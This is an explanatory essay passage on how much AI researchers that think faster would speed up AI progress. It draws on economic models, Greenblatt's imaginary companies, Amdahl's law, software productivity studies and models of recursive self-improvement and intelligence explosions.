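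Recent evidence counts against Kelly's claim about trade-offs. Amodei reports that AI systems get predictably better at essentially every measurable cognitive skill as developers add computing power and training tasks. He runs an AI company, and skills that nobody can measure may lag behind. Still, the same general-purpose models now write software and work on unsolved mathematical problems, which we wouldn't expect from Kelly's rule.

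Kelly also argues that intelligence should be finite because temperature, space and speed are, and he asks why humans couldn't already be at the maximum. Intelligence probably is finite, but the limit could still be far above human level. In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a supernova, whose power is also finite but far greater than a fireproof suit can withstand.

Kelly's most relevant argument is about the material that minds run on. In theory, any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation if it has unlimited time and memory. No real computer has either, so he concludes that only something very like human tissue could think very like a human. This doesn't rule out a human mind running on silicon, since computers that are too slow now may be fast enough later. But he may well be right that the AI people build will think differently from us. Even MIRI expects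 weaker AIs to have a strange mix of superhuman and subhuman skills. People who imagine such an AI as a fast person will probably be wrong about which tasks are easy for it.

### When does extra time make up for less ability?

Extra time helps some minds much more than others. Suppose a mind has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try and can recognise a solution when it finds one. It has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 tries, and a more than 99% chance within 500. A dog has no chance of solving an algebra problem on any try, so even a million tries wouldn't help it.

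Many problems require several insights in a row. If a proof needs five, each with a 1% chance, an attempt at the whole proof has a 1 in 10 billion chance of success, and a mind that makes a million attempts has only a 1 in 10,000 chance. But a mind that can tell after each step whether it got that step right needs about 100 tries per step, or 500 altogether. So the value of speed depends heavily on whether a mind can judge its own unfinished work.

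Kurzweil gave a different estimate of how much extra computation improves a mind when Kelly asked him for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. He said that ability rises one level at a time, and that each extra level takes exponentially more computation. He didn't give a factor, but if each level takes ten times as much as the one before, a million times the computation raises ability by six levels. Making a mind a million times faster might therefore make it only somewhat better.

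Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has proposed rating ability directly by human time. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), he calls a system a t-AGI (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A one-second AGI beats them at recognising objects or spotting ungrammatical sentences. According to *What is the t-AGI framework?*, a one-month AGI would beat them at supervising large projects, writing an operating system or making new scientific discoveries. A one-year AGI would beat them at almost everything, because people can break most longer projects into shorter pieces. The explainer also describes a group version, in which the AI must beat n experts working together for time t.

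On this scale, t is the experts' time, not the AI's. A one-month AGI might finish its work in an hour or take two months, so Ngo's rating separates how good a system is from how fast it runs. But the scale still measures systems against human work, so no value of t would describe a system that could solve problems people would never solve in any amount of time.

The best-known experiment on time budgets is METR's RE-Bench (2024), which compared AI agents with human experts on seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the people. With eight hours, the people were slightly ahead, and with a total of 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the agents. Lack of speed doesn't explain why the agents fell behind, since they could write and test solutions more than ten times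 faster than the experts. The agents did best when they split a long budget into many short attempts and kept the best result, whereas the people gained more by continuing to improve the solution they already had.

Those agents ran on 2024 models. By METR's measurements, the length of task that AI can complete has been doubling every few months, so the point at which people start to outperform agents has presumably moved well beyond eight hours. But RE-Bench is still a clear case in which faster thinkers lost to slower ones who made better use of their time.

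Harder problems now test what AI can do with a long but fixed budget. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved conjectures. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, took 652 that were still open in August 2026 and selected 68 for their interest and difficulty. An AI has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a computer language that lets software check every step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced the benchmark on September 1. Each AI gets one attempt per problem, with up to $300 and 72 hours. At 10 to 100 times human speed, 72 hours would equal one to ten months of continuous human work, although $300 would pay a human mathematician for less than a week. Of the five systems in the first test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%).

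That is a low score, but these were problems that people had failed to solve. It also reflects only one attempt on a small budget. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counted 17 of the 68 as solved by late October. The count includes anyone's solutions, so some may have come from newer models, bigger budgets or people working without AI. It therefore can't show how many more problems the same system would have solved with unlimited money and time.

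How an AI reaches a solution may reveal more than how long it takes. Quanta Magazine describes an AI proof from 2026 that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems. This was more than repetition, but it resembles what a very fast human might do. A person with a few thousand years could learn every branch of mathematics and try each one on every open problem. A proof that was verified in Lean but that mathematicians still couldn't understand after years of study would be better evidence of a mind as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a dog's.

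## How much more would a laboratory of faster researchers achieve?

If a company replaced its researchers with AIs that thought 50 times faster, it would get 50 years of thinking in every calendar year, but almost certainly less than 50 years of research, because researchers also wait for experiments, equipment and one another. The progress multiplier is how many times faster research advances with AI than with human researchers alone. How large would it be when the AIs started work, before any of their discoveries made them even faster?

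Most attempts to answer this question are about laboratories that study AI itself. Faster researchers would help these laboratories more than many others, because AI experiments run on computers, while a laboratory that studies ageing has to wait for its mice to grow old.

### Three imaginary companies

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) approach the question by first considering slower researchers. The essay, mainly the work of AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, compares three imaginary companies. NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company a few years from now. SlowCorp has far less time and fewer people than NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp has far more of both.

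| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | All at today's median for a leading AI company | Typical of a leading company that has hired quickly | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| AI chips (Nvidia H100s) | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
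| Total labour, in person-years | About 15 | 4,000 | 10 million |
| Chips per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

The last two rows follow from the others. AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent a single calendar year in which AI researchers work 50 times faster than people, with the same 10 million chips as NormalCorp. Only part of that speedup comes from faster thinking. Working around the clock accounts for a factor of three, and better coordination for some of the rest.

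Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year, about five weeks, to match SlowCorp's entire output. Moving from SlowCorp to NormalCorp would therefore speed up progress at least tenfold. The move from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar, except that the workforce grows 50-fold instead of fivefold, so it should help at least as much. His best guess is that AutomatedCorp would make progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

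To explore whether speeding researchers up would help as much as slowing them down hurts, Greenblatt imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than we do and whose best AI researchers are only as good as our median ones. The aliens might conclude that faster researchers would hardly help them because computing was already the bottleneck, the input that limits output when the others are plentiful. If he is right about SlowCorp, they would be wrong, and we have no obvious way to tell whether we are making the same mistake.

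He already allows for steeply diminishing returns. NormalCorp has about 260 times SlowCorp's labour but makes only ten times as much progress. If the same relationship continued, AutomatedCorp's 2,500-fold increase in labour would make progress about 25 times faster, slightly more than he guesses. With the λ of 0.75 that MacAskill and Moorhouse used for the whole economy, progress would be about 350 times faster.

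The tenfold figure is still a guess, since nobody has run an AI company for one week with half a billion chips. Someone who thinks SlowCorp would get a third as much done as NormalCorp should expect AutomatedCorp to be only a few times faster. Greenblatt accepts this. He mainly wants an explanation from people who think SlowCorp would do far worse than NormalCorp but AutomatedCorp would do only a little better.

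### Why the gain might be smaller than the loss

One possible explanation is crowding, because extra researchers help less when there are already a lot of them. Greenblatt allows for this by making SlowCorp's workforce only five times smaller than NormalCorp's but AutomatedCorp's 50 times larger. That amounts to a λ of about 0.7 for the fivefold change and 0.3 for the 50-fold change, since 5^0.7 and 50^0.3 are both roughly 3.

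A week is also awkwardly short for people, who need time to get started. Greenblatt suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks to make up for this, though he still expects the cut from a year to a week to hurt more than the extension to 50 years helps. The best researchers may also matter more than typical ones, and SlowCorp loses its best people altogether, while AutomatedCorp only gets more people as good as NormalCorp's best.

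A more basic worry is the balance between people and computing. NormalCorp presumably hires staff and buys chips until another dollar spent on either would help about equally. A wheat farm in that position would lose most of its crop if it lost 99% of its water, but would gain little from 100 times as much water. Greenblatt doubts that AI research is like this. The field's computing grew more than ten-million-fold in the 12 years after AlexNet, an influential image-recognition system, and extra people and extra chips remained useful throughout.

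Commenters on *Slow corporations* found several weaknesses in that reply. One pointed out that the field had years to adapt to more computing, whereas SlowCorp suddenly has 625,000 chips per researcher and methods designed for a tiny fraction of that. It couldn't finish a normal large training run, which takes more than a week. A SlowCorp that had always worked under these conditions would have automated more of its experiments and learned to train models in a day. So part of SlowCorp's handicap comes from the sudden change, and AutomatedCorp gets no corresponding benefit. This seems right, and it means ten is too high for a minimum. The commenter tried to imagine how the better-adapted SlowCorp would perform, but gave up.

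Another commenter argued that the scarce input is the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest models. That number has not grown ten-million-fold, because the largest models have grown along with the computers. Small experiments may be a poor replacement. The commenter doubted that any number of tests on models the size of GPT-2, from 2019, would have led to today's reasoning models, because models that small aren't capable enough to benefit from the techniques involved.

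A reply in the same thread suggested that AutomatedCorp could aim for smaller models. Using a thousandth of the training computing would lose it the equivalent of a bit over four years of better algorithms, but it could then run a great many full-size experiments. At 20 times the usual pace, it would make up the loss in under three months. The plan is sensible if the methods it discovers still work on larger models, but several people in the thread thought they often wouldn't. The reply pointed out that some old methods have kept working through enormous increases in scale, including the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

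Someone else worried that a thousand AI research groups might come up with only 20 different ideas, each repeated 50 times, and thought a tenfold speed-up was more likely than a 20-fold one.

### Thinkism

Kelly, the writer who denies that minds form a ladder, calls the belief that faster or better thinking is enough "thinkism". In a 2008 essay of that name on his blog, The Technium, he imagines that an AI smarter than any person appears on Kurzweil's 97th birthday, in February 2045. He says not much would happen the next day. Nobody can discover how cells age just by reading everything biologists have written, because biologists haven't yet collected the necessary data. Somebody has to do the experiments, and cells take days, months or years to respond. Even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

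Kelly quotes a scenario in which a new AI solves protein folding within hours, as an example of what thinkism leads people to expect. The AI system AlphaFold has since become very good at predicting protein shapes, and its creators won a Nobel Prize. But it learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades working out. Kelly was right that the data had to come first, though he may have underestimated how much a machine could do with existing data.

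Kelly argues against the idea that AI would make scientific progress instant. He doesn't deny that AI would speed up science, and he hopes for a significant acceleration. A laboratory working 20 times faster would still take about 18 days to do a year's research, so Greenblatt's estimate is compatible with most of what Kelly says.

Amodei turns the same concern into a question about how much extra intelligence is worth when everything else stays the same. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and more pilots are little use once every plane has one. He lists five things that could hold back a very intelligent AI in the way that a shortage of planes holds back pilots:

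- The outside world has its own speed. Cells, animals and machines take time to respond, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose constraints through laws, clinical trials and habits. Amodei thinks that regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power and supersonic flight.
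- Physical laws set absolute limits, for example on how many transistors fit on a chip before it becomes unreliable.

Animal lifespans and clinical trials don't delay AI research, so Kelly's best examples don't apply to it, but researchers can still run short of computing power and data. If AI finds ways around many of these limits over time, as Amodei expects, a multiplier calculated for the first year could be too low for the tenth.

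### When a tenth of the work can't go faster

At these speeds, even a little waiting greatly limits the overall speed-up. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and the researchers spend 10 of them waiting for experiments that nobody can hurry. If everything else goes 50 times faster, the other 90 days shrink to 1.8 and the project takes 11.8 days, which is about 8.5 times faster. Researchers who thought infinitely fast would still have to wait 10 days, so the speed-up can never exceed tenfold.

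In general, if a share f of the work can't speed up and the rest goes s times faster, then

progress multiplier = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. It gives these results:

| Share that can't speed up | Multiplier when the rest is 50 times faster | Highest possible multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 25% | 3.8 | 4 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 10 |
| 5% | 14.5 | 20 |
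| 1% | 34 | 100 |

If speed were AutomatedCorp's only advantage, the fixed share would have to be about 8% for Greenblatt's minimum of ten and about 3% for his best guess of 20, but nobody knows the true share nearly that precisely.

The formula also assumes that the researchers keep working the same way. In the example, they spend 85% of the project waiting after the speed-up, so they would have good reason to look for ways to wait less, and they would have 50 times as much thinking time to find them. If they managed with half as many experiments, the project would go 14.7 times as fast instead of 8.5.

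### What AI researchers expect

AI researchers might have a better idea of how much of their work could go faster. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked each one to imagine that 30 equally skilled AI copies of every employee were working 30 times as fast, giving the company 900 times as much labour. Its computing power for experiments would keep growing at the usual rate, and it would have enough extra to run the copies.

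| Researcher | Estimate of progress in the automated company | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years' progress in 2; 10 years' in 4 or 5; 30 years' in 10 | 1.5; 2 to 2.5; 3 |
| 2 | 5 years' progress in 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years' progress in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years' progress in 0.3; 10 years' in 3 or 4 | 10; 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | 3 years' progress in 1; 10 years' in 1 or 2 | 3; 5 to 10 |

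Forethought summarises these estimates as a speed-up of 2 to 20 times, but only one researcher expected a figure close to 20, and about half of the figures are close to 3. Over longer periods, Researcher 4's multiplier falls, perhaps because the easy gains would run out, while Researcher 5's rises.

Most of the researchers thought the main obstacle would be the time experiments take to run. One said experiments already had to wait for computing, so extra thinking wouldn't make an enormous difference. They disagreed much more about how much more extra thinking could get out of the computing they had. Researcher 1 estimated that running experiments at a smaller scale whenever possible would speed up experimental work by 5%, while Researcher 3 estimated a tenfold speedup. One researcher thought good scientists already choose experiments about as well as noisy results allow. Another thought a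 few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so AIs that picked more of those could gain a lot.

These estimates are weak evidence for any particular multiplier. They come from only five people, all of whom the interviewers already knew, and Forethought thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. None of the five had experienced the situation they were talking about. Their estimates do give some reason to doubt that AI research is nearly all thinking. If a 30-fold increase in speed only triples progress, the fixed-share formula implies that about 31% of the work can't go faster.

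### Can thinking replace computing?

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other, as with planes and pilots. In AI research, thinking and computing power could be substitutes if clever researchers can tell which experiments would fail and skip them. They are complements if every good idea needs its own test that uses a lot of computing power.

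Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing, a company that keeps its costs down will increase its computing per researcher by σ per cent. Values above 1 mean that the inputs are substitutes, and values below 1 mean that they are complements. In the usual formula,

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

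F is research effort, K is computing, L is labour and γ is the weight on computing. Here is what happens to research effort when labour increases and computing doesn't, with equal weights on the two:

| σ | 50 times the labour | 2,500 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 7.1 | 50 |
| 2.58 | 19 | 820 |

AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times NormalCorp's labour, so it might have 820 times the research effort or no more than before, depending on σ. (When σ is 0.5, the formula is the same as the one for a fixed share of work, with half of the work fixed.)

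Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The companies' use of computing per employee rose by a larger factor than its relative price fell, which gives a σ of 2.58. On that estimate, thinking can replace computing quite easily.

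They then repeated the analysis, replacing the amount of computing with the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, since larger models may need larger experiments. This is the input that the commenter on *Slow corporations* had in mind. They estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

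The estimates differ because a unit of computing got cheaper over the decade while a full-size experiment got more expensive. If the relevant input is computing, the companies were switching to it after its price fell. If it is full-size experiments, the companies kept paying for them as the price rose, presumably because their researchers couldn't do without them.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and the companies don't publish how much computing they use for research. They assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That makes the number of full-size experiments the same for every company in every year, and they warn that this could make the lower estimate badly wrong. The higher estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing differently,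 which would make the inputs weak complements.

The assumption about research computing may also be far off. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The paper also describes earlier findings by Whitfill and Wu, two of its nine authors, as inconclusive.

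If σ is exactly 1, we can roughly estimate the gain from what companies spend. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. AutomatedCorp's extra labour would then multiply research effort by the cube root of 2,500, or about 14, which is within Greenblatt's range of 10 to 20. But with σ at 0.5 and the same weights, the gain would be only 1.5-fold. Greenblatt's range is therefore reasonable but depends heavily on σ, which nobody has managed to measure.

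AI might get more out of the same amount of computing by choosing better experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report a study that compared how well human researchers and Claude, Anthropic's AI, decided what to do in AI research. Claude models released in 2025 made better decisions than the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. This gives some support to the idea that better decisions can substitute for computing, but a better decision doesn't necessarily save much computing.

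### Weak links

The same reasoning applies to the different kinds of labour within a project. If they are complements, the slowest one limits the project's speed. Jones and Tonetti make the same point about the whole economy in their work on weak links.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies a similar model to AI research. It distinguishes greater efficiency, which gets more AI work out of each chip, from greater capability, which reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The distinction is useful, but the model leaves out computing for experiments, so it can't settle the argument about SlowCorp.

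Better researchers might eventually matter more than faster ones. In the project where a tenth of the work can't speed up, making the researchers 500 times faster instead of 50 raises the multiplier from 8.5 to only 9.8. If they stay 50 times faster but are clever enough to halve the fixed share, the multiplier rises to 14.5.

### Faster coding and slower results

Nobody has built AutomatedCorp, but many software companies have given their developers AI that writes code much faster than people can. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who took up AI tools with similar ones who didn't, and counted commits, which are saved changes to code. Tools that complete a programmer's lines raised commits by 40%. The total gain reached 140% with interactive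 coding agents and 180% with agents that work on their own.

Much less of this reached users. Demirer and colleagues report that the same developers started 50% more projects but put out only 30% more releases. App stores gained a moderate number of new apps, but people didn't use apps more than before. Demirer and colleagues put the elasticity of substitution (σ) between AI and human effort at 0.25, which makes the two strong complements.

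We can also put their figures into the fixed-share formula. If coding became 2.8 times faster and releases only 1.3 times as frequent, about 64% of the work of releasing software didn't speed up. Even instant coding would then increase releases by only 56%.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of one software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set the goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the company's code, which a colleague normally checks before it goes in. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

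The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Not all of that was necessarily due to AI. To isolate its effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after taking up AI, relative to the output in the same months of coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither of them statistically secure. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows as people use AI more.

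The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the company was unusually well suited to AI. It paid for AI tools without limiting their use, and He and colleagues treat their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

Code review became the bottleneck. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. It coped largely by automating reviews too. The share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. Developers didn't have to undo more of the changes afterwards, so quality probably didn't collapse, though this measure misses mistakes that nobody has noticed yet.

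Something similar may be happening more widely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that across 224 organisations, mostly AI developers, people were less likely to review pull requests written with AI, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the figures by contributor removes the gap, so a few very active people may account for it.

These studies don't refute Greenblatt's estimate, because AutomatedCorp would have different bottlenecks. Its reviewers and managers would be as fast as its researchers, and people would slow it down only if the company insisted on human checks. But the studies suggest that companies will code much faster well before they get results much faster, at least while people still do some of the essential work.

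Most of the evidence on AI research itself comes from researchers' reports of their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a figure of about four times from Anthropic's staff using Claude Mythos Preview. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Even if it is accurate, total research effort would rise by less, because labour is only one of the inputs. If salaries are a third of the cost and σ is 1, researchers who are four times as productive raise total research effort by only about 60%.

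Controlled experiments would be better evidence, but they are getting harder to run. A METR trial in 2025 found that experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI. In February, METR (2026) reported that its follow-up gave an unreliable result, because many developers wouldn't take part if they might have to work without AI. The people who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would underestimate the benefit. METR thinks developers now get a bigger speed-up from AI than they used to.

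AI companies could learn more from a trial that gave research teams random amounts of labour and computing, although it would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If the gain from doubling both were larger than the two separate gains multiplied together, labour and computing would be complements, and a laboratory like AutomatedCorp would soon run short of computing for experiments.

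## What happens if progress makes the researchers faster still?

AIs that do research on computers could speed up the computers they run on, and so become faster researchers. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff was one of the first people to work out where that might lead. He listed the milestones he expected, including self-improving AI between 1991 and 2045. He also calculated that once machines did the research on machines, computing power would rise to infinity at a finite date, which he called the "infinity point".

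Yudkowsky gave a shorter version in *Staring into the Singularity* (1996). Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research. AIs that match human researchers then take over, running on the computers they are improving. Their first doubling also takes two years. But now they think twice as fast, so they fit the next two years of work into one calendar year, and the two years after that into six months. The total is

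2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years.

After 20 doublings, the researchers are about a million times faster than people, and two minutes remain before the four years are up. The next doubling has to take one minute, and nobody could design, manufacture and install a new computer in that time. The series therefore has to break down before it ends, and the important question is how far it could get first.

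In this version, the researchers run at a constant speed until each doubling is complete. If they benefit from every small improvement as soon as they make it, they finish sooner. Let A be their speed, with 1 as the human level. At human speed, A grows at a continuous rate of (ln 2)/2, or about 35% a year, which doubles it every two years. At speed A, the researchers do A years of work per calendar year, so the growth rate is A times as high:

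dA/dt = (ln 2 / 2) × A²

The solution is A = 1 / (1 − (ln 2 / 2) × t), which goes to infinity after 2/ln 2, or about 2.9 years. The first doubling takes 1.44 years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Kremer's theory of population gives the same curve, with more people in place of faster researchers.

### Feedback without an explosion

Yudkowsky assumes that speed keeps doubling after a fixed amount of work. Suppose instead that progress is linear in the researchers' own time, so that each year of work adds half of the *original* speed. Researchers at speed A do A years of work per calendar year, so dA/dt = A/2. Their speed therefore grows exponentially, doubling every 1.4 years. The feedback turns linear growth into exponential growth, just as it turns Yudkowsky's exponential growth into hyperbolic growth. Exponential growth need not be dramatic. Princeton CITP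 gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest, whose balance grows exponentially without the saver ever experiencing a "wealth explosion".

The idea production function covers all these cases. If research effort S rises in proportion to the level of technology A, the equation becomes

(dA/dt)/A = constant × A^(λ − β)

When λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as technology advances, and progress accelerates. When λ is smaller, the growth rate falls and progress fades. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. Here are four cases, all starting with a doubling that takes one year:

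| Case | λ | β | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's argument | 1 | 0 | 6 months | 3 weeks | 2 years |
| Ideas get somewhat harder to find | 0.75 | 0.6 | 11 months | 8 months | 10 years |
| Linear progress in researchers' own time | 1 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year | never |
| Values for the whole economy | 0.75 | 2.4 | 3.1 years | 97 years | never |

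With the values that MacAskill and Moorhouse used for the whole economy, the feedback is far too weak to sustain itself. In the second case, ideas get harder to find, so each doubling takes more work than the last, but the doublings still come faster because the number or speed of the researchers rises even more. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the same point about AI, where an improvement can require more work than the previous one but take less time.

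### The time each round takes

The equation assumes that every improvement helps the researchers immediately. If a new generation of computers always took at least a month to build, however fast its designers thought, Yudkowsky's first five doublings, which shorten from two years to six weeks, would be unchanged. From the sixth onwards, each would take a month. Speed would then rise about 4,000-fold a year, which is extremely fast but only exponential.

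The philosopher Toby Ord generalises this in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He defines the generation time as the time needed to go once around the loop, and shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Economists' models tend to leave out the generation time, which makes such growth look easier to achieve than it is.

Ord also describes a neglected kind of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Suppose each generation takes a month, and successive generations improve on the last by factors of 2, 4, 8 and so on. After a year, the total improvement is 2^78, or about 3 × 10^23. Proving that growth can't reach infinity is therefore not very reassuring. Even a loop that stopped after ten doublings would leave researchers a thousand times faster.

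### Speed explosions and intelligence explosions

The argument so far concerns only speed. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good made a different argument, about machines that become more intelligent. He wrote that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design even better machines, so an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes a speed explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a faster one, from an intelligence explosion, in which each designs a more intelligent one. Either could happen without the other, but they work well together. Chalmers imagines machines that take two years of their own time to build successors that are twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. If that could go on indefinitely, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within four calendar years.

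The argument about intelligence depends on the claim that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers, quoted in the forum post *Why AI may not foom*, calls this the proportionality thesis, and he recognises that it might be false. If a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain over infinitely many generations is only 21%. The speed explosion could still continue, producing an immensely fast mind only slightly cleverer than the first, to which Vinge's question about the fast dog would apply.

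*Why AI may not foom* also tries a model in which a mind's ability and its knowledge of how to think each grow at a rate proportional to the product of the two. Runs with a variety of settings suggested a sudden, extremely sharp takeoff. But an equation of this form produces hyperbolic growth, so choosing it already assumes the explosion.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked for better evidence on what he saw as the main issue, "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much thinking ability a mind gains by working on improving minds. He looked at evidence such as computer chess, Moore's law and human evolution. Our ancestors' brains grew several-fold over a few million years, which he took as a sign that natural selection didn't face steeply diminishing returns to better brains. That is suggestive, but natural selection doesn't work the way researchers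 do. The growth of language and culture may also have made bigger brains more valuable, which would hide diminishing returns. Yudkowsky knew the evidence was open to dispute, and proposed that each side write down its assumed returns as a curve and specify which historical facts would refute it.

### Why software might be different

Economists have since estimated such curves for AI software, which they measure by its efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. This measure suits the argument well because a company whose models need half as much computing power to run can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The productivity of the whole economy suits it less well, because doubling that does not automatically double the number of researchers.

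Over a long period of steady growth, we can estimate the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, by dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort. For the whole economy, this gives 1.25% / 4%, or about 0.31. AI software has improved much faster. Cunningham and colleagues note that the computing power needed to match one measure of GPT-2's performance fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. But research effort has also grown very fast, and r is above 1 only if the software improved faster than the effort grew.

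Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares how quickly efficiency has improved in several kinds of AI. The efficiency of image recognition doubled every 15 or 16 months, and that of translation every four to six. The efficiency of a program that played the video game Dota doubled every 25 days, though over a short period. The training efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months, and the price of running a model of fixed ability halved about every 3.6 months. Forethought settles on a doubling time of six months. It argues that efficiency is probably growing faster than the number of human researchers, so r is above 1 and a software-only explosion is possible.

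The number of researchers isn't the only thing that grew, though. AI companies also gave them much more computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues count both, estimate that research effort has roughly tripled each year, and use an r of 1. They also list other estimates of how fast efficiency has improved, which give very different results if we divide them by the same growth in research effort:

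| Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times (training small models) | 0.37 |
| 2.5 times (training the largest models) | 0.83 |
| 3 times (training language models) | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times (the whole process, first estimate) | 1.1 |
| 10 times (the whole process, second estimate) | 2.1 |

The estimates lie on both sides of 1, so we can't tell from them whether the loop would accelerate or fade. Software is still a much better candidate for acceleration than the economy as a whole, since even the lowest estimate is above the economy's 0.31. Software's r may be higher because AI is a young field with many easy improvements left, in which case r will fall as researchers use them up.

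Many known improvements to algorithms help only when developers also use more computing power. In an extreme model that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the size of the computer limits how useful an algorithm can be, so better algorithms alone would soon stop improving AI. But developers may have found methods that suit large computers because they expected to have them. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for different methods.

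### From the loop to the calendar

To predict dates, forecasters often estimate how long people would take to get from one kind of AI to the next, then divide by a progress multiplier. A well-known forecast of this kind accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. The scenario's premise, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, is that AI that automates its own research could go from human level to a "country of geniuses" in under a year.

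One step in the forecast starts with a superhuman coder, an AI that programs better and faster than a company's best engineers, and ends with a superhuman AI researcher. Kokotajlo and colleagues guessed that people without AI help would need about four years for this step. They put the progress multiplier at 5 when it begins and 25 when it ends. At a constant 5, four years of work take almost ten months, and at a constant 25 they take about two. If the multiplier rises by a steady percentage with each bit of progress, the step takes

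(4/5) × (1 − 1/5) / ln 5 = 0.40 years,

or about five months.

In the forecast, the last two steps to superintelligence require 19 and 95 years of human work, but the multiplier rises to 250 and then 2,000, so the same calculation gives about four months and two months. The three steps together fit 118 years of human work into ten months. If the multiplier stopped rising at 25, they would take about five years.

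Nobody can check most of these inputs. The 95 years are a guess at how long people would take unaided to build something nobody yet knows how to build, and a multiplier of 2,000 is far outside anyone's experience. Transformer adds that AIs may run short of data, because generating and checking their own training problems is much harder in messier fields than in mathematics and coding.

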